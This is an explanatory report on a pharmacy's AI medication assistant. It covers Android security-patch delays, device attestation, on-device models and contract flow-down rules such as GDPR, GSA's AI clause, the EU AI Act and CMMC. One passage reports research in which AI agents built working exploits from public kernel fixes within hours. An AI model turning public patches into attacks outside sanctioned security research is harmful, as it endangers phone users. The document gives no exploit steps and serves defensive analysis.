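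Android updates are slow because manufacturers have to make many versions of each one. *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Samsung needs about 20,000 variations of each update to cover its combinations of model, country and carrier.

An updated phone shows a date in its settings, called the security patch level. A date of July 5, 2025 means the manufacturer claims to have included the fixes in the bulletins up to that month. An app can read this date, so it looks like an easy way for the pharmacy to tell which phones its promise covers.

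### Where the delays came from

*Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) used data from 20,400 phones and tablets whose owners had installed a research app. It compared the Android version each device ran between 2011 and 2015 with 11 critical vulnerabilities that affected every make. On average, 87.7% of devices were exposed to at least one. This figure leaves out devices that had received an update that might have contained the fix. The average device got 1.26 updates a year.

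Thomas and colleagues also devised a security score out of 10:

score = 4f + 3u + 6 / (1 + e^m)

Here f is the share of devices free of known critical vulnerabilities, u is the share running the newest version their manufacturer ships, and m is the average number of known vulnerabilities not yet fixed on any device. For Android as a whole, f was 0.123, u was 0.0523 and m was 0.53, for a score of 0.49 + 0.16 + 2.22 = 2.87. More than three-quarters of the points came from the last term, because fixes usually existed on some device but few people had them. Google's own Nexus devices scored 5.17, and LG scored highest among the other manufacturers, at 3.97.

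Thomas and colleagues concluded that manufacturers were the main bottleneck for updates, since customers installed them fairly quickly once they could. After a new version first appeared on a phone of a particular model, half the phones of that model had it within 30 days, while Android versions in general took 350 days to reach half of all devices.

In 2018 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reported on the same problem. It used answers from eight manufacturers, including Apple, Google and Samsung, and information from six carriers, according to Hunton's *FTC Recommends Steps to Improve Mobile Device Security Update Practices*. How long and how often a phone got updates varied widely, even among phones with the same price, manufacturer or carrier, and buyers had little way of finding out beforehand. The agency recommended that manufacturers consider guaranteeing a minimum support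 period and sending security fixes separately from other updates, but it didn't require either.

Acar and colleagues, one of whom works at Google, later examined 367,000 update records for 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google, covering 2014 to 2023. Samsung accounts for about 97% of the records, so this is mainly a study of Samsung. Samsung typically moves a phone from monthly to quarterly and then to twice-yearly support as it ages. The average delay after Google's bulletin was 25 days with monthly support, 42 with quarterly and 62 with twice-yearly. The study's overall Samsung average of 140 days is misleading because Samsung assigned some early patch levels years late.

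Updates also depend on where the customer lives. Among Samsung phones with monthly support, those in Switzerland typically received 38 updates with an 18-day delay, while those in Jamaica received 15 with a 52-day delay.

Carriers made little difference on average. Carrier versions of Samsung phones with monthly support got updates after 29 days, compared with 26 for other versions. But four US carrier versions of the Galaxy Z Fold3 had received no update for almost ten months while Samsung still listed the phone for monthly support. Acar and colleagues matched 142 known vulnerabilities, six of them critical, to those phones. Diaz (2026) reports in *Missing Pixel security patches?* that Pixel owners on T-Mobile also had delays, getting November's update only alongside December's.

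### What the patch date leaves out

The patch date is useful only if the manufacturer included the fixes that date implies. *Mind the Gap* (Lell and Nohl, 2018) describes how the security firm SRLabs tested this without relying on manufacturers' claims. The researchers compiled Android's source code before and after each fix, using many compiler settings because they didn't know which ones a manufacturer had used. They removed details that change from build to build, such as memory addresses, and hashed the rest. They then searched phones' software for code that matched either the repaired or the unrepaired version. In 2018, they could test for 164 important fixes.

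Some phones lacked fixes that their patch dates implied they had. The number of missing fixes seemed to depend partly on the chip. Phones with Samsung chips were missing fewer than 0.5 important fixes on average, compared with 9.7 for phones with MediaTek chips.

These first figures were too high, and Schlabs (2018) added a correction to *The Android ecosystem contains a hidden patch gap* two months later. SRLabs had mixed manufacturers' official software with versions made by volunteers, which often lacked more fixes. Some tests also failed to detect fixes that manufacturers had adapted instead of copying unchanged. After improving the tests, SRLabs still found gaps, but they were shrinking. *The Android patch ecosystem* (Schlabs and Lell, 2020) reports an average of 0.7 missed fixes per official build in 2018 and fewer than 0.3 in 2019. A missing fix doesn't always leave a phone open to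 attack, since the faulty code may be unused or the manufacturer may have blocked the attack another way.

A manufacturer can also leave out fixes without making a false claim. Google defines two patch levels each month. The one ending in 01 covers Android's own components, while the one ending in 05 also covers the kernel and chips. Acar and colleagues found that Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically used the 01 level and Google the 05 level. Two phones that show the same month may therefore have different protection, so the pharmacy should check the whole date.

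Even the fuller patch level covers only the vulnerabilities listed in Google's bulletins. In *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?*, Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy (2024) collected 3,676 chip vulnerabilities from the four companies that make nearly all Android phone chips. Google's bulletins included 59% of such vulnerabilities in 2021 but only 25% in 2023, largely because MediaTek and Unisoc had growing numbers of vulnerabilities and didn't submit them all. For about 41% of the vulnerabilities whose fixes should have had time to reach phones, no manufacturer's update notes mentioned a fix. Some phones may have received unannounced fixes, but their owners can't tell. Klischies and colleagues matched 131 vulnerabilities to the chip in the Galaxy Z Fold3, for which Acar and colleagues had found 11.

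The kernel has the same problem, even on Google's own phones. Acar and colleagues found that Pixels received every monthly patch level without delay. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) instead checked Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 software for individual Linux fixes, covering 17 vulnerabilities that AI agents had exploited on Android. Google's bulletins listed only three of the 17. Of the Pixel software versions examined, 64.1% contained at least one of these vulnerabilities that was already public on the day Google released that version.

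The delay often arose between Google's kernel and Google's own phones. For example, a repaired version of the relevant kernel became available on July 1, 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still on an older, vulnerable branch on September 15. The phone had received three software releases in that time, two of which updated the kernel. A phone can therefore get regular updates from the company that develops Android and still lack a particular fix.

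The studies measured these typical waits:

| Part of the route | Typical wait | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linux fix to Google's kernel releases | 21.5 days | Shehada and Qian, 201 cases |
| Linux fix to Pixel 9 or 10 software | 181 days | Shehada and Qian, 8 cases |
| Chipmaker's announcement to phone update | 71 days | Klischies and colleagues, 24,226 pairs of vulnerability and phone |
| Google's bulletin to Samsung update | 25 to 62 days | Acar and colleagues, by level of support |
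| First phone of a model updated to half of them | 30 days | Thomas and colleagues, 2011 to 2015 |

The rows overlap and come from different years, so they can't be added up to get a total. The 181-day figure is provisional because it covers only eight cases, and nine others still had no fix. The chip figure is uncertain too, since another passage of the same paper gives a median of 52 days. But even the lower figure leaves attackers plenty of time, since Shehada and Qian's AI agents took a median of 14.3 hours to build a working attack from a public fix.

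### Google's attempts to speed up updates

Google's oldest tool is the Compatibility Definition Document, a list of requirements for Android phones. Manufacturers run automated tests to check their phones against it, and they must pass before Google will license the Play store and its other apps to them. This gives Google power over them, because few manufacturers outside China can sell a phone without Play. The tests help ensure that the pharmacy's app works on phones from different companies, but they don't guarantee regular fixes. Large manufacturers that passed the tests still sold phones that SRLabs found were missing patches.

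With Android 8 in 2017, Google began Project Treble, which uses a standard interface to separate Android from chip-specific code. Previously, the companies had to adapt each Android update to every phone's chip. With Treble, a manufacturer could update Android without waiting for new chip software. Acar and colleagues found that the Samsung phones with the most updates had all launched with Android 9 or 10, and they credit this separation. The evidence is suggestive, but those phones were also expensive flagships, which Samsung supports better anyway. Treble also can't speed up fixes to the chip's own software, which still have to come from the chipmaker.

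Project Mainline, introduced with Android 10, goes further by turning some parts of the system into modules that Google can update through Google Play, without the manufacturer or carrier. There were 25 such modules when Acar and colleagues wrote. This is the most convincing of the remedies because it removes two companies from the update process, but it doesn't cover the kernel or the chip software, where many of the long delays occur. Because Google can also change part of a phone's operating system between the manufacturer's updates, the pharmacy can't identify a configuration from the manufacturer's version number alone.

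Google itself also builds the core of the kernel for newer phones, and manufacturers add drivers as separate modules. One repaired core could therefore serve many phones, but each phone stays on a dated branch that gets only selected fixes. Of the eight fixes that Shehada and Qian saw reach a Pixel, four arrived only when Google moved the phone to another branch.

In 2025 Google tried giving manufacturers less to do each month. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025) describes a system in which monthly bulletins contain only urgent fixes, such as those for bugs attackers are already using, and most other fixes come in larger quarterly bulletins. Of the 120 bulletins up to July 2025, that month's was the first with no fixes, while September's had 119. Google told the outlet that it prioritizes the highest-risk vulnerabilities.

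A drawback of the change is that manufacturers now learn of many bugs several months before the public does, and tens of thousands of engineers can read the advance notices. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused alternative version of Android, worry that attackers will get hold of the details during those months.

It is hard to tell whether the new schedule has helped. In 2025, the large bulletins came in March, June, September and December. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) report numbers that don't fit that pattern. Either Google has changed the schedule or far more fixes have become urgent. *Google issues Android security updates* (Arntz, 2026) reports that many users couldn't get October's fixes right away.

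### Asking the phone for proof

The pharmacy shouldn't trust a patch date just because the phone displays it, since someone who has modified the phone can change it. Android addresses this with key attestation, which works much like server attestation. The phone's secure hardware signs a certificate that gives the patch dates of Android and the chipmaker's code and shows whether the phone started with approved software. Google holds the key that serves as the root of trust.

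The certificate proves only which patch date the phone's software reports, not that the phone has every fix that date implies. If a manufacturer forgot a fix, genuine hardware will still sign the wrong date.

People have also extracted some of the signing keys and shared them online. Owners of modified phones use these keys to make their phones pass as unmodified. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, but it only helps if the pharmacy's server checks it. Manufacturers traditionally installed the same key in batches of around 100,000 phones to avoid giving each customer a traceable identifier, so revoking a key also causes unmodified phones from the same batch to fail. Newer phones instead fetch their own short-lived keys from Google, so a stolen key affects one phone and soon expires.

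Most developers use Play Integrity, a service in which Google examines the evidence and returns a simple label. The basic label has few requirements. The middle label means the phone is genuine and runs software Google has certified. Since May 2025, a phone with Android 13 or later has needed a security update from the past year to get the strongest label.

A year is a generous limit. Acar and colleagues estimated that a phone has an average of 76 known vulnerabilities three months after its last update and 382 after two years. Requiring a date from the past 90 days would be safer, but it would also turn away phones that their manufacturer still supports. A patch is already several weeks old when it reaches a Samsung phone, and it keeps aging until the next update:

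| Samsung's level of support | Age of patch on arrival | Time to next update | Age just before next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 25 days | 30 days | 55 days |
| Quarterly | 42 days | 53 days | 95 days |
| Twice-yearly | 62 days | 91 days | 153 days |

With a 90-day limit, the patch on a typical phone with twice-yearly support would be too old about two-thirds of the time, since (153 − 90) / 91 ≈ 0.69. The owner could fix this only by buying another phone. People with older and cheaper phones also need medication advice, so the pharmacy might accept patches up to 180 days old for general questions and require a recent patch before showing a prescription history.

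Play Integrity also excludes people who have replaced their phone's software for better privacy. A Pixel running GrapheneOS can prove through key attestation that it started with genuine GrapheneOS software, but it doesn't get the middle or strongest Play Integrity label because Google hasn't certified that system. An up-to-date GrapheneOS phone can therefore fail a check that a certified phone with an eleven-month-old patch passes. Android Authority reports that under its 2025 schedule, Google also stopped releasing the source code of monthly fixes, so most alternative systems could no longer ship monthly updates.

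Google defines the labels in terms of certification and lets each developer decide what to do with a phone that lacks a label. That's reasonable, since Google can't vouch for software it hasn't tested, but most developers will follow the label, so Google's certification will determine who can use their apps. The pharmacy could instead use key attestation directly and accept the published keys of alternative systems it trusts. It would then have to keep its list of accepted keys up to date and defend its choices.

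### When the model is on the phone

The pharmacy could avoid many of the problems with hosts by running the model on the phone. Questions would never reach a host, so the privacy promise would no longer depend on an attested server. Google offers a small model for phones, Gemini Nano, through an Android service called AICore. AICore downloads the model, keeps it up to date and lets several apps share one copy.

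Only some phones have Gemini Nano. It first appeared on the Pixel 8 Pro in December 2023 and then spread to other expensive phones, including Samsung's Galaxy S24 series. Customers with cheaper phones would need a model in the cloud, so the pharmacy would have to test two products and explain two privacy promises.

Even phones that have Gemini Nano may run different versions of it. In late 2025, the Pixel 9 ran nano-v2 and the Pixel 10 ran nano-v3. An app could check whether the model was available, still downloading or missing, and could read the base version's name, but it couldn't pin a version or get a hash of the weights. Key attestation doesn't verify the model either, because it describes the operating system the phone booted, and AICore downloads the model later. So the app got a model name without proof that it was accurate, which is about what an ordinary cloud host would provide.

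These models are also heavily compressed. Google's first two versions of Gemini Nano had 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, with each parameter stored in 4 bits. Kaya didn't test Gemini Nano, but the 4-bit experiments on open models of similar size are a good reason not to rely on safety scores from a larger or uncompressed related model.

For the dosing promise, the pharmacy would need to test each version separately. With four versions of the model in use, the 5,000 hours of reading it had planned would become 20,000, and an update to any version would restart that version's count. The app could block any version the pharmacy hasn't tested, as long as the version's name changes whenever the model does.

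The pharmacy could instead include an open-weight model in its own app. It would then know which weights every customer has, and it could check their hash. But the download could be several gigabytes, older phones might run the model too slowly, and chips could still round its calculations differently. Whichever model the pharmacy uses, the code that inserts the dose from the label can at least be identical on every phone.

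### Apple's phones and the European rule

Apple designs the iPhone, its main chip and its operating system, so it can release a fix for every supported model on the same day without waiting for another manufacturer to adapt it. Klischies and colleagues cite an older study in which Apple and Microsoft had updates ready for 76% to 78% of their operating systems' vulnerabilities on the day they made those vulnerabilities public. Comparing this with Android's chip fixes isn't fair, because a company that controls the whole product can delay the announcement until its update is ready, although that ability is itself an advantage of having one vendor.

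Apple's on-device model is simpler for developers too. Since 2025, apps have been able to use a model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple updates along with the operating system. The pharmacy would have fewer versions to test, though it would still have to repeat its tests after such an update, and only newer iPhones can run the model.

The European Union has tried to get some of these benefits from many manufacturers by law. Since June 20, 2025, its ecodesign rules for phones and tablets sold there have required free operating system updates for at least five years after a manufacturer stops selling a model. Security updates must reach customers within four months of the corresponding update to the underlying system. The FTC had only recommended that manufacturers consider a guaranteed support period.

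The rule applies to manufacturers "if they provide" updates, so a manufacturer could argue that it need not produce any, as long as it doesn't charge for those it does. The four-month deadline is also modest. Half of the chip fixes in Klischies and colleagues' data took no more than 71 days, although the slowest 5% took at least 266. Those delays start from the chipmaker's announcement, but the EU's four months start later, when the operating system's update comes out, so the law doesn't limit how long a fix waits at a chipmaker or at Google.

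## Passing obligations down a chain of contracts

The pharmacy can't order a chipmaker to release a fix sooner, because the two companies have no contract. Normally only the parties to a contract, who lawyers say are in privity, can enforce it. The usual way around this is a flow-down clause, which obliges a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers, who may have to impose it on theirs.

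### Where the pharmacy's contracts end

The medication assistant might depend on these contracts:

| Parties | Subject | Can the pharmacy enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and pharmacy | The assistant | Yes, and so can the customer |
| Pharmacy and host | Running the model | Yes |
| Pharmacy and label supplier | Drug labels | Yes |
| Pharmacy and Google | Distributing the app through Play | Yes, but it doesn't cover how Android handles text |
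| Host and model developer | The right to run the model | No |
| Host and a log-storage company | Keeping error logs | No |
| Host and server maker | Hardware | No |
| Customer and phone seller | The phone | No |

Suppose the hosting contract requires the host to delete each conversation within an hour. The host pays another company to store its error logs, and an error report sometimes includes a customer's message. If the hosting contract has a flow-down term and the host obeys it, the log company has promised the host that it will also delete messages within an hour. If the log company then keeps a message for a month, the pharmacy can claim against the host, and the host can claim against the log company.

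If the host forgot to pass the term on, the pharmacy can still claim against the host. But the log company has broken no promise, so nobody can use a contract to make it delete the message. The duty stops at the first contract that leaves it out, and the pharmacy usually can't read the contracts further down. The pharmacy could ask to be named in the log company's contract as a third party who can enforce the term. Many legal systems allow this, though a large host has little reason to arrange it for one customer.

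The amount that can be recovered also shrinks along the chain. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the leak costs the pharmacy $3 million. The hosting contract limits claims to a year's fees, which are $200,000, and the log company's contract limits them to $10,000. The pharmacy then bears $2.8 million of the loss, the host $190,000, and the log company, which caused the leak, $10,000. Everyone has kept to the flow-down term, but the log company has little financial reason to be careful.

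### The European model for personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, holds each company in a chain responsible for the next. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. For European customers, the pharmacy would be the controller, the host would be its processor, and the log company would be a sub-processor.

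Under Article 28, the host needs the pharmacy's written permission before it brings in the log company. If the pharmacy has given general permission in advance, the host must tell the pharmacy about each new sub-processor so it can object. Article 28(4) requires the host to put the same data protection obligations it owes the pharmacy into its contract with the log company. If the log company fails to meet them, the host remains fully liable to the pharmacy.

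This last rule gives the host a reason to choose its suppliers carefully, and means the pharmacy doesn't have to pursue a company it has never dealt with. The pharmacy still has to know who those suppliers are. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said that controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available.

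Copying a duty works well for personal data because "delete this within an hour" means the same thing to every company that holds the data. It works less well for the dosing promise because each supplier has a different guarantee to give, so each contract needs its own terms.

### The US government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies, wrote such terms for large language models in 2026. It published a draft clause in March, a second draft in June and the final version in September.

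The March draft put the main duties on the contractor, which GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines as the company with the direct contract. It also covered "service providers", meaning any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that many of these companies have no direct contract with the government, and that contractors would have to enforce the government's rules through chains of suppliers they often can't see or control. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the draft also banned foreign AI outright, including open-source model components.

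The June draft replaced the broad category with four roles: developer, service provider, system integrator and system operator. Each had its own set of terms for the contractor to pass down, and Holland & Knight (2026) noted that these terms would reach companies outside the main contract. The draft also softened the foreign AI ban to a duty to make maximum use of models under US control. PilieroMazza describes two ways for a contractor to show it had checked its suppliers, either by passing the terms down or by collecting attestations from them. (An attestation here is a company's signed statement about itself, with no hardware behind it.)

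Even with the roles named, different parts of the industry disagreed about who should carry the duties. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most contractors only integrate or use models and can't answer for what is inside them. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the clause limited to model developers because ordinary service providers probably couldn't comply. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to exclude developers that publish a model but don't host it. Nvidia commented that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as quoted in Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

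The most convincing objection concerned open-weight models. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of these models. Anyone can download the weights and build a product for the government without telling the developer. The developer then has no contract to amend and may not know it has become a government supplier, so it can hardly send a notice within 72 hours.

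### Duties that follow the data

GSA dropped the four roles from the final clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026. The clause is a class deviation, a policy that GSA can use immediately while formal rulemaking follows. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that a contractor must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, and that the clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data. The contractor therefore has to pass the clause only to suppliers that meet both conditions.

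Imagine that a federal health agency buys the pharmacy's assistant for its patients. The questions and answers would be government data, and the pharmacy would be the contractor. The clause would probably apply to its suppliers like this:

| Supplier | Handles the data? | Does AI work? | Must the pharmacy pass the clause down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model developer that receives prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
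| Model developer that never receives prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Developer that only publishes weights | No | Yes | No |
| Label supplier | Perhaps, if it receives product requests | No | No |

So the clause could start or stop applying to a developer even if its model stayed the same. For example, Anthropic would have met both conditions under Bedrock's June 2026 terms for Claude Fable 5, but probably wouldn't under the later terms, which keep prompts with Amazon.

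That makes sense for the privacy promise, because a company that never receives a conversation can't leak it. It fits the dosing promise less well, because the developer has more influence than anyone over whether the model approves an overdose, even if it never sees government data. The pharmacy would still owe the agency duties about the model's behavior, but the clause wouldn't require the pharmacy to get matching promises from the developer.

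Rules are also hard to pass down for open-weight models. Will reports that contractors don't have to pass down the rules on foreign control for open-source components, including fully open models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights. Models that publish only their weights don't get this exception, but their developers usually don't handle government data, so there may be no subcontractor to receive the rules. The contractor would probably have to check the model's origin itself.

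### What the contractor has to do

The contractor must use best efforts to vet and oversee its subcontractors, but even proper vetting could let a bad supplier through. As evidence of its efforts, the contractor can show the terms it passed down, its subcontractors' attestations and records of its own checks. Even if all of these are in order, a host's server could still be keeping every conversation. The pharmacy should therefore also ask the host for hardware attestation, at least for the software that handles messages.

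If the contractor discovers a material violation of the clause, it has 72 hours to notify the government. In a chain of contracts, such deadlines can add up. Suppose the log company, the host and the pharmacy each have 72 hours from learning of a leak to tell the next party. The agency could then learn of the leak nine days after the log company did. To cut that to three days, the pharmacy would need shorter deadlines further down the chain, such as 24 hours for each company.

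The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, makes its output substantially more biased, or makes the model less truthful or capable. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice isn't an advance warning. With a million sessions a day, an update that raised overdose approvals from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would produce about 7,000 in those seven days, in addition to any before the change was identified. In 2025 Anthropic needed weeks to find the faults on its own servers, and the pharmacy would have a less direct view of such faults.

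The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, without waiting for a notice. Zava notes that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for these tests, and that they apply to the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for its users. The deployed system is the right thing to test, since scaffolds and system prompts can change a model's safety. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

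Some of what the government may test for is hard to define. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports testing for bias but doesn't know exactly what the clause means by "unsolicited ideological content". A contractor can't pass down a duty to avoid something nobody has defined. A specific limit, such as a maximum dose on a label, is much easier to put into a contract.

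The clause also requires a contractor to make reasonable efforts, before it retires or replaces a model, to offer the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. But if another company decides to retire the model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and try to provide the successor when it becomes available. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. A pharmacy using that version could have run a 30-day comparison only because Anthropic's notice was long enough.

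If the government ends a contract because the contractor broke it, the contractor may have to pay for decommissioning the system. The clause caps this liability at 25% of the value of the affected order, so the pharmacy would owe at most $500,000 on a $2 million order. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) shows that the June draft already included a cap on these costs. The cap makes it easier for a small integrator to accept the contract, but decommissioning is only one of the costs an unsafe assistant can cause.

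GSA also gave the clause priority over conflicting terms of service, including terms that users accept with a click. That helps the agency in a dispute with the pharmacy. But the clause can't by itself change the host's contract with the pharmacy, so the pharmacy could owe the agency testing rights that the host never granted. The pharmacy should settle this with the host before it signs.

Unlike the pharmacy, GSA can insist on such terms because it buys for the whole federal government. Zava suggests that private buyers copy the structure of the clause and ask vendors to demonstrate each right during a trial, for example by calling the successor model or running a test on the live system. This is good advice even for a buyer with little bargaining power, since a vendor that can't demonstrate a right then probably can't deliver it later.

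### The written agreement in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some suppliers to make an agreement even if they otherwise wouldn't have one. Article 25 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many medical products. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market or repurposes a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk use. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. If EU law treats the medication assistant as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the assistant would probably be high-risk and the pharmacy would be its provider.

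Article 25(4) requires the provider and any third party supplying AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for the product to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Read literally, this covers the model developer as well as the host, so the pharmacy would have a contract with a company it previously dealt with only through the host.

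Another part of the article applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the necessary information and technical access. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could put such a statement in its standard terms, and the pharmacy would then have to find a different supplier or do without the information and access.

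The Act exempts third parties that publish tools or components under a free and open-source license from the written agreement, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. This leaves a gap similar to the one in GSA's clause. The pharmacy may need an agreement with the developer of an open model, which may have no staff assigned to sign one and no income from the pharmacy to pay for the help.

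The penalties in the 2024 text fall mainly on the pharmacy. Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking certain duties, which include the provider's own duties under the Act but not those in Article 25. A supplier that refuses to help could therefore expose the pharmacy to this fine without facing it too, although EU countries can set penalties for other infringements.

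The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, deferred the high-risk rules. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until then, the pharmacy has to negotiate for the information it wants.

Even a signed agreement may not get the pharmacy the right information. The developer doesn't know that many customers ask about children's syrup, so it has no reason to test for that. The pharmacy can't list the internal changes that affect dosing advice in a contract, because it doesn't know which ones do. Both may also regard the details as trade secrets. A separate part of the Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators basic documentation, including acceptable uses, input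 formats and maximum input length. This helps with building the app, but it doesn't include an error rate for any task.

A better agreement would specify which events each company must report, so that neither has to guess what the other considers important. For example, the developer could promise to announce any change to the weights, the default settings or the software that prepares inputs, whether or not it expects the change to matter. The pharmacy could promise in return to report any dosing error that its own tests trace to the model.

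### Rules that developers impose on app makers

Model developers also impose duties on the companies that use their models. To get access, a customer accepts a usage policy that lists permitted and forbidden uses, often even when another company hosts the model. The policy then binds the pharmacy, which has to write terms that require its own customers to stay within the policy.

These policies can affect the assistant directly. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids using its services for tailored advice that requires a license, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review medical guidance before it reaches a consumer, and requires the business to disclose that it uses AI. If pharmacists had to spend one minute reading each of a million daily sessions, the pharmacy would need about 2,080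 of them working eight-hour shifts every day.

Having ordinary code insert the dose from the label would be more practical, but the pharmacy would need to ask the developer whether that still counts as medical advice. If the pharmacy doesn't ask and the developer later decides that it does, the developer could cut off access and take the assistant offline for everyone.

Developers have trouble enforcing these policies when another company runs the model. A developer can search recent prompts on its own service for signs of abuse, but Anthropic now has to rely on Amazon to notice a forbidden use on Bedrock. The June 2026 terms would have let Anthropic check for forbidden uses itself, but customers would have had less privacy.

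Privacy and enforcement therefore conflict. If the host deletes everything immediately and runs the model in a trusted execution environment, neither the host's staff nor the developer can review the conversations. An automatic filter inside the environment could block some forbidden requests and report only a count, but it would miss violations that depend on facts outside the text, such as whether a pharmacist is involved.

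The developer of an open-weight model may not know who is running it. Google's terms for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, use flow-down to deal with this. Anyone who distributes the model or offers it as a hosted service must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreements. If a host leaves them out, the pharmacy may never hear of the restrictions, and Google gets no automatic notice of the omission. Other developers publish models under the Apache 2.0 license, which has no use restrictions to pass down.

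### How flow-down worked in US defense

The US Defense Department has relied on flow-down for cybersecurity for years. Contractors that held sensitive but unclassified defense information had until the end of 2017 to meet 110 security requirements, and they had to put the clause imposing those requirements into their contracts with subcontractors that handled such information. By signing the contract, a company in effect declared that it complied, but nobody routinely checked whether it did.

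In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a group of contractors and found that they weren't consistently meeting the requirements. Some didn't take basic precautions, such as using multifactor login and strong passwords or fixing known vulnerabilities. Some also failed to oversee the outside companies that protected their networks, so the requirements weren't reliably enforced even one level down the chain. The department itself didn't always know which of its contracts involved sensitive information. The auditors didn't choose a random sample, so their findings don't give a failure rate for the whole industry.

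From late 2020, contractors had to assess themselves against the 110 requirements and report a score between −203 and 110. The department could look up these scores, but they weren't necessarily accurate. MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

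MORSECORP had also used an outside company to host its email for more than four years without making sure the host met the required security standard. In 2025, MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. A whistleblower's lawsuit had brought the case to the government, after neither the flow-down clause nor the self-reported score exposed the problem.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which adds outside checks to the existing requirements. Under the rules that took effect in November 2025, the first phase still relied mostly on self-assessment. The second phase was scheduled to start on November 10, 2026, with new contracts involving the more sensitive information generally requiring a certificate from an accredited outside assessor. If the main contractor needs such a certificate, any subcontractor that handles the same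 kind of information needs one too, so the main contractor no longer has to rely only on the subcontractor's word.

The certification began too recently to show whether security has improved. But the earlier record is a strong argument against accepting signed statements alone, especially from companies several contracts away. GSA's clause currently depends on much the same kind of evidence that the Defense Department found inadequate, although the government also has the right to run its own tests, a check the early defense clause lacked in practice.

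An AI version of CMMC would have to keep up with faster changes. A defense certificate at this level lasts three years, and the company confirms each year that it still complies. That suits locked doors and login rules, which change slowly, but hosted models change much faster. If an assistant calls its model by a name like chat-latest, a three-year certificate could describe a model that customers no longer use. An outside assessor could instead certify how the pharmacy controls changes and repeats its tests, and the tests would provide the evidence for each new version.

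## Who can credibly sign the promise

An outside assessor can certify how the pharmacy controls changes, but a customer who follows dangerous advice still needs a company that will take responsibility for the advice. Any company in the chain could sign the promise, but the promise is credible only if that company can keep it and will lose something if it doesn't.

### Four tests of a signer

A credible signer controls the likely causes of failure, sees a failure when it happens, can stop the product, and can pay for the harm. A company that doesn't control those causes depends on other companies' work to keep its promise. If it can't see failures, it will first learn of them through legal claims, and if it can't stop the product, the failures will continue. A company with $50,000 that promises to pay $3 million can pay only $50,000.

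The table applies these tests to seven candidates. It treats the app developer as a separate firm that writes the app for the pharmacy.

| Candidate | Control over the cause | Sight of a failure | Power to stop the product | Means to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | The chip and its keys only | Almost none | Indirect: it can revoke a chip's certificate | Strong |
| Operating-system vendor | The phone's system, shared with the phone maker | Crashes and malware, not bad advice | Strong: it can remove the app from its store | Strong |
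| Model developer | Strong over the weights, none over the prompt | Only if it receives conversations | Strong for a closed model, none for downloaded weights | Varies |
| Host | Server software and settings | Server faults, and text only if it can read it | Strong | Usually strong, but contracts cap it |
| App developer | Prompt, scaffold and dose check | Good if complaints reach it | Only through the pharmacy | Often weak |
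| Integrator | Choice of suppliers, and the final check | Best, because customers complain to it | Strong | Good for a pharmacy chain, poor for a start-up |
| Independent assessor | None | Only what companies show it | None, unless a law or contract requires its approval | Usually weak |

Nobody passes all four tests for the whole product. Intel could easily pay for any harm the assistant causes, but it would never know about it. The best signer therefore depends on the kind of promise:

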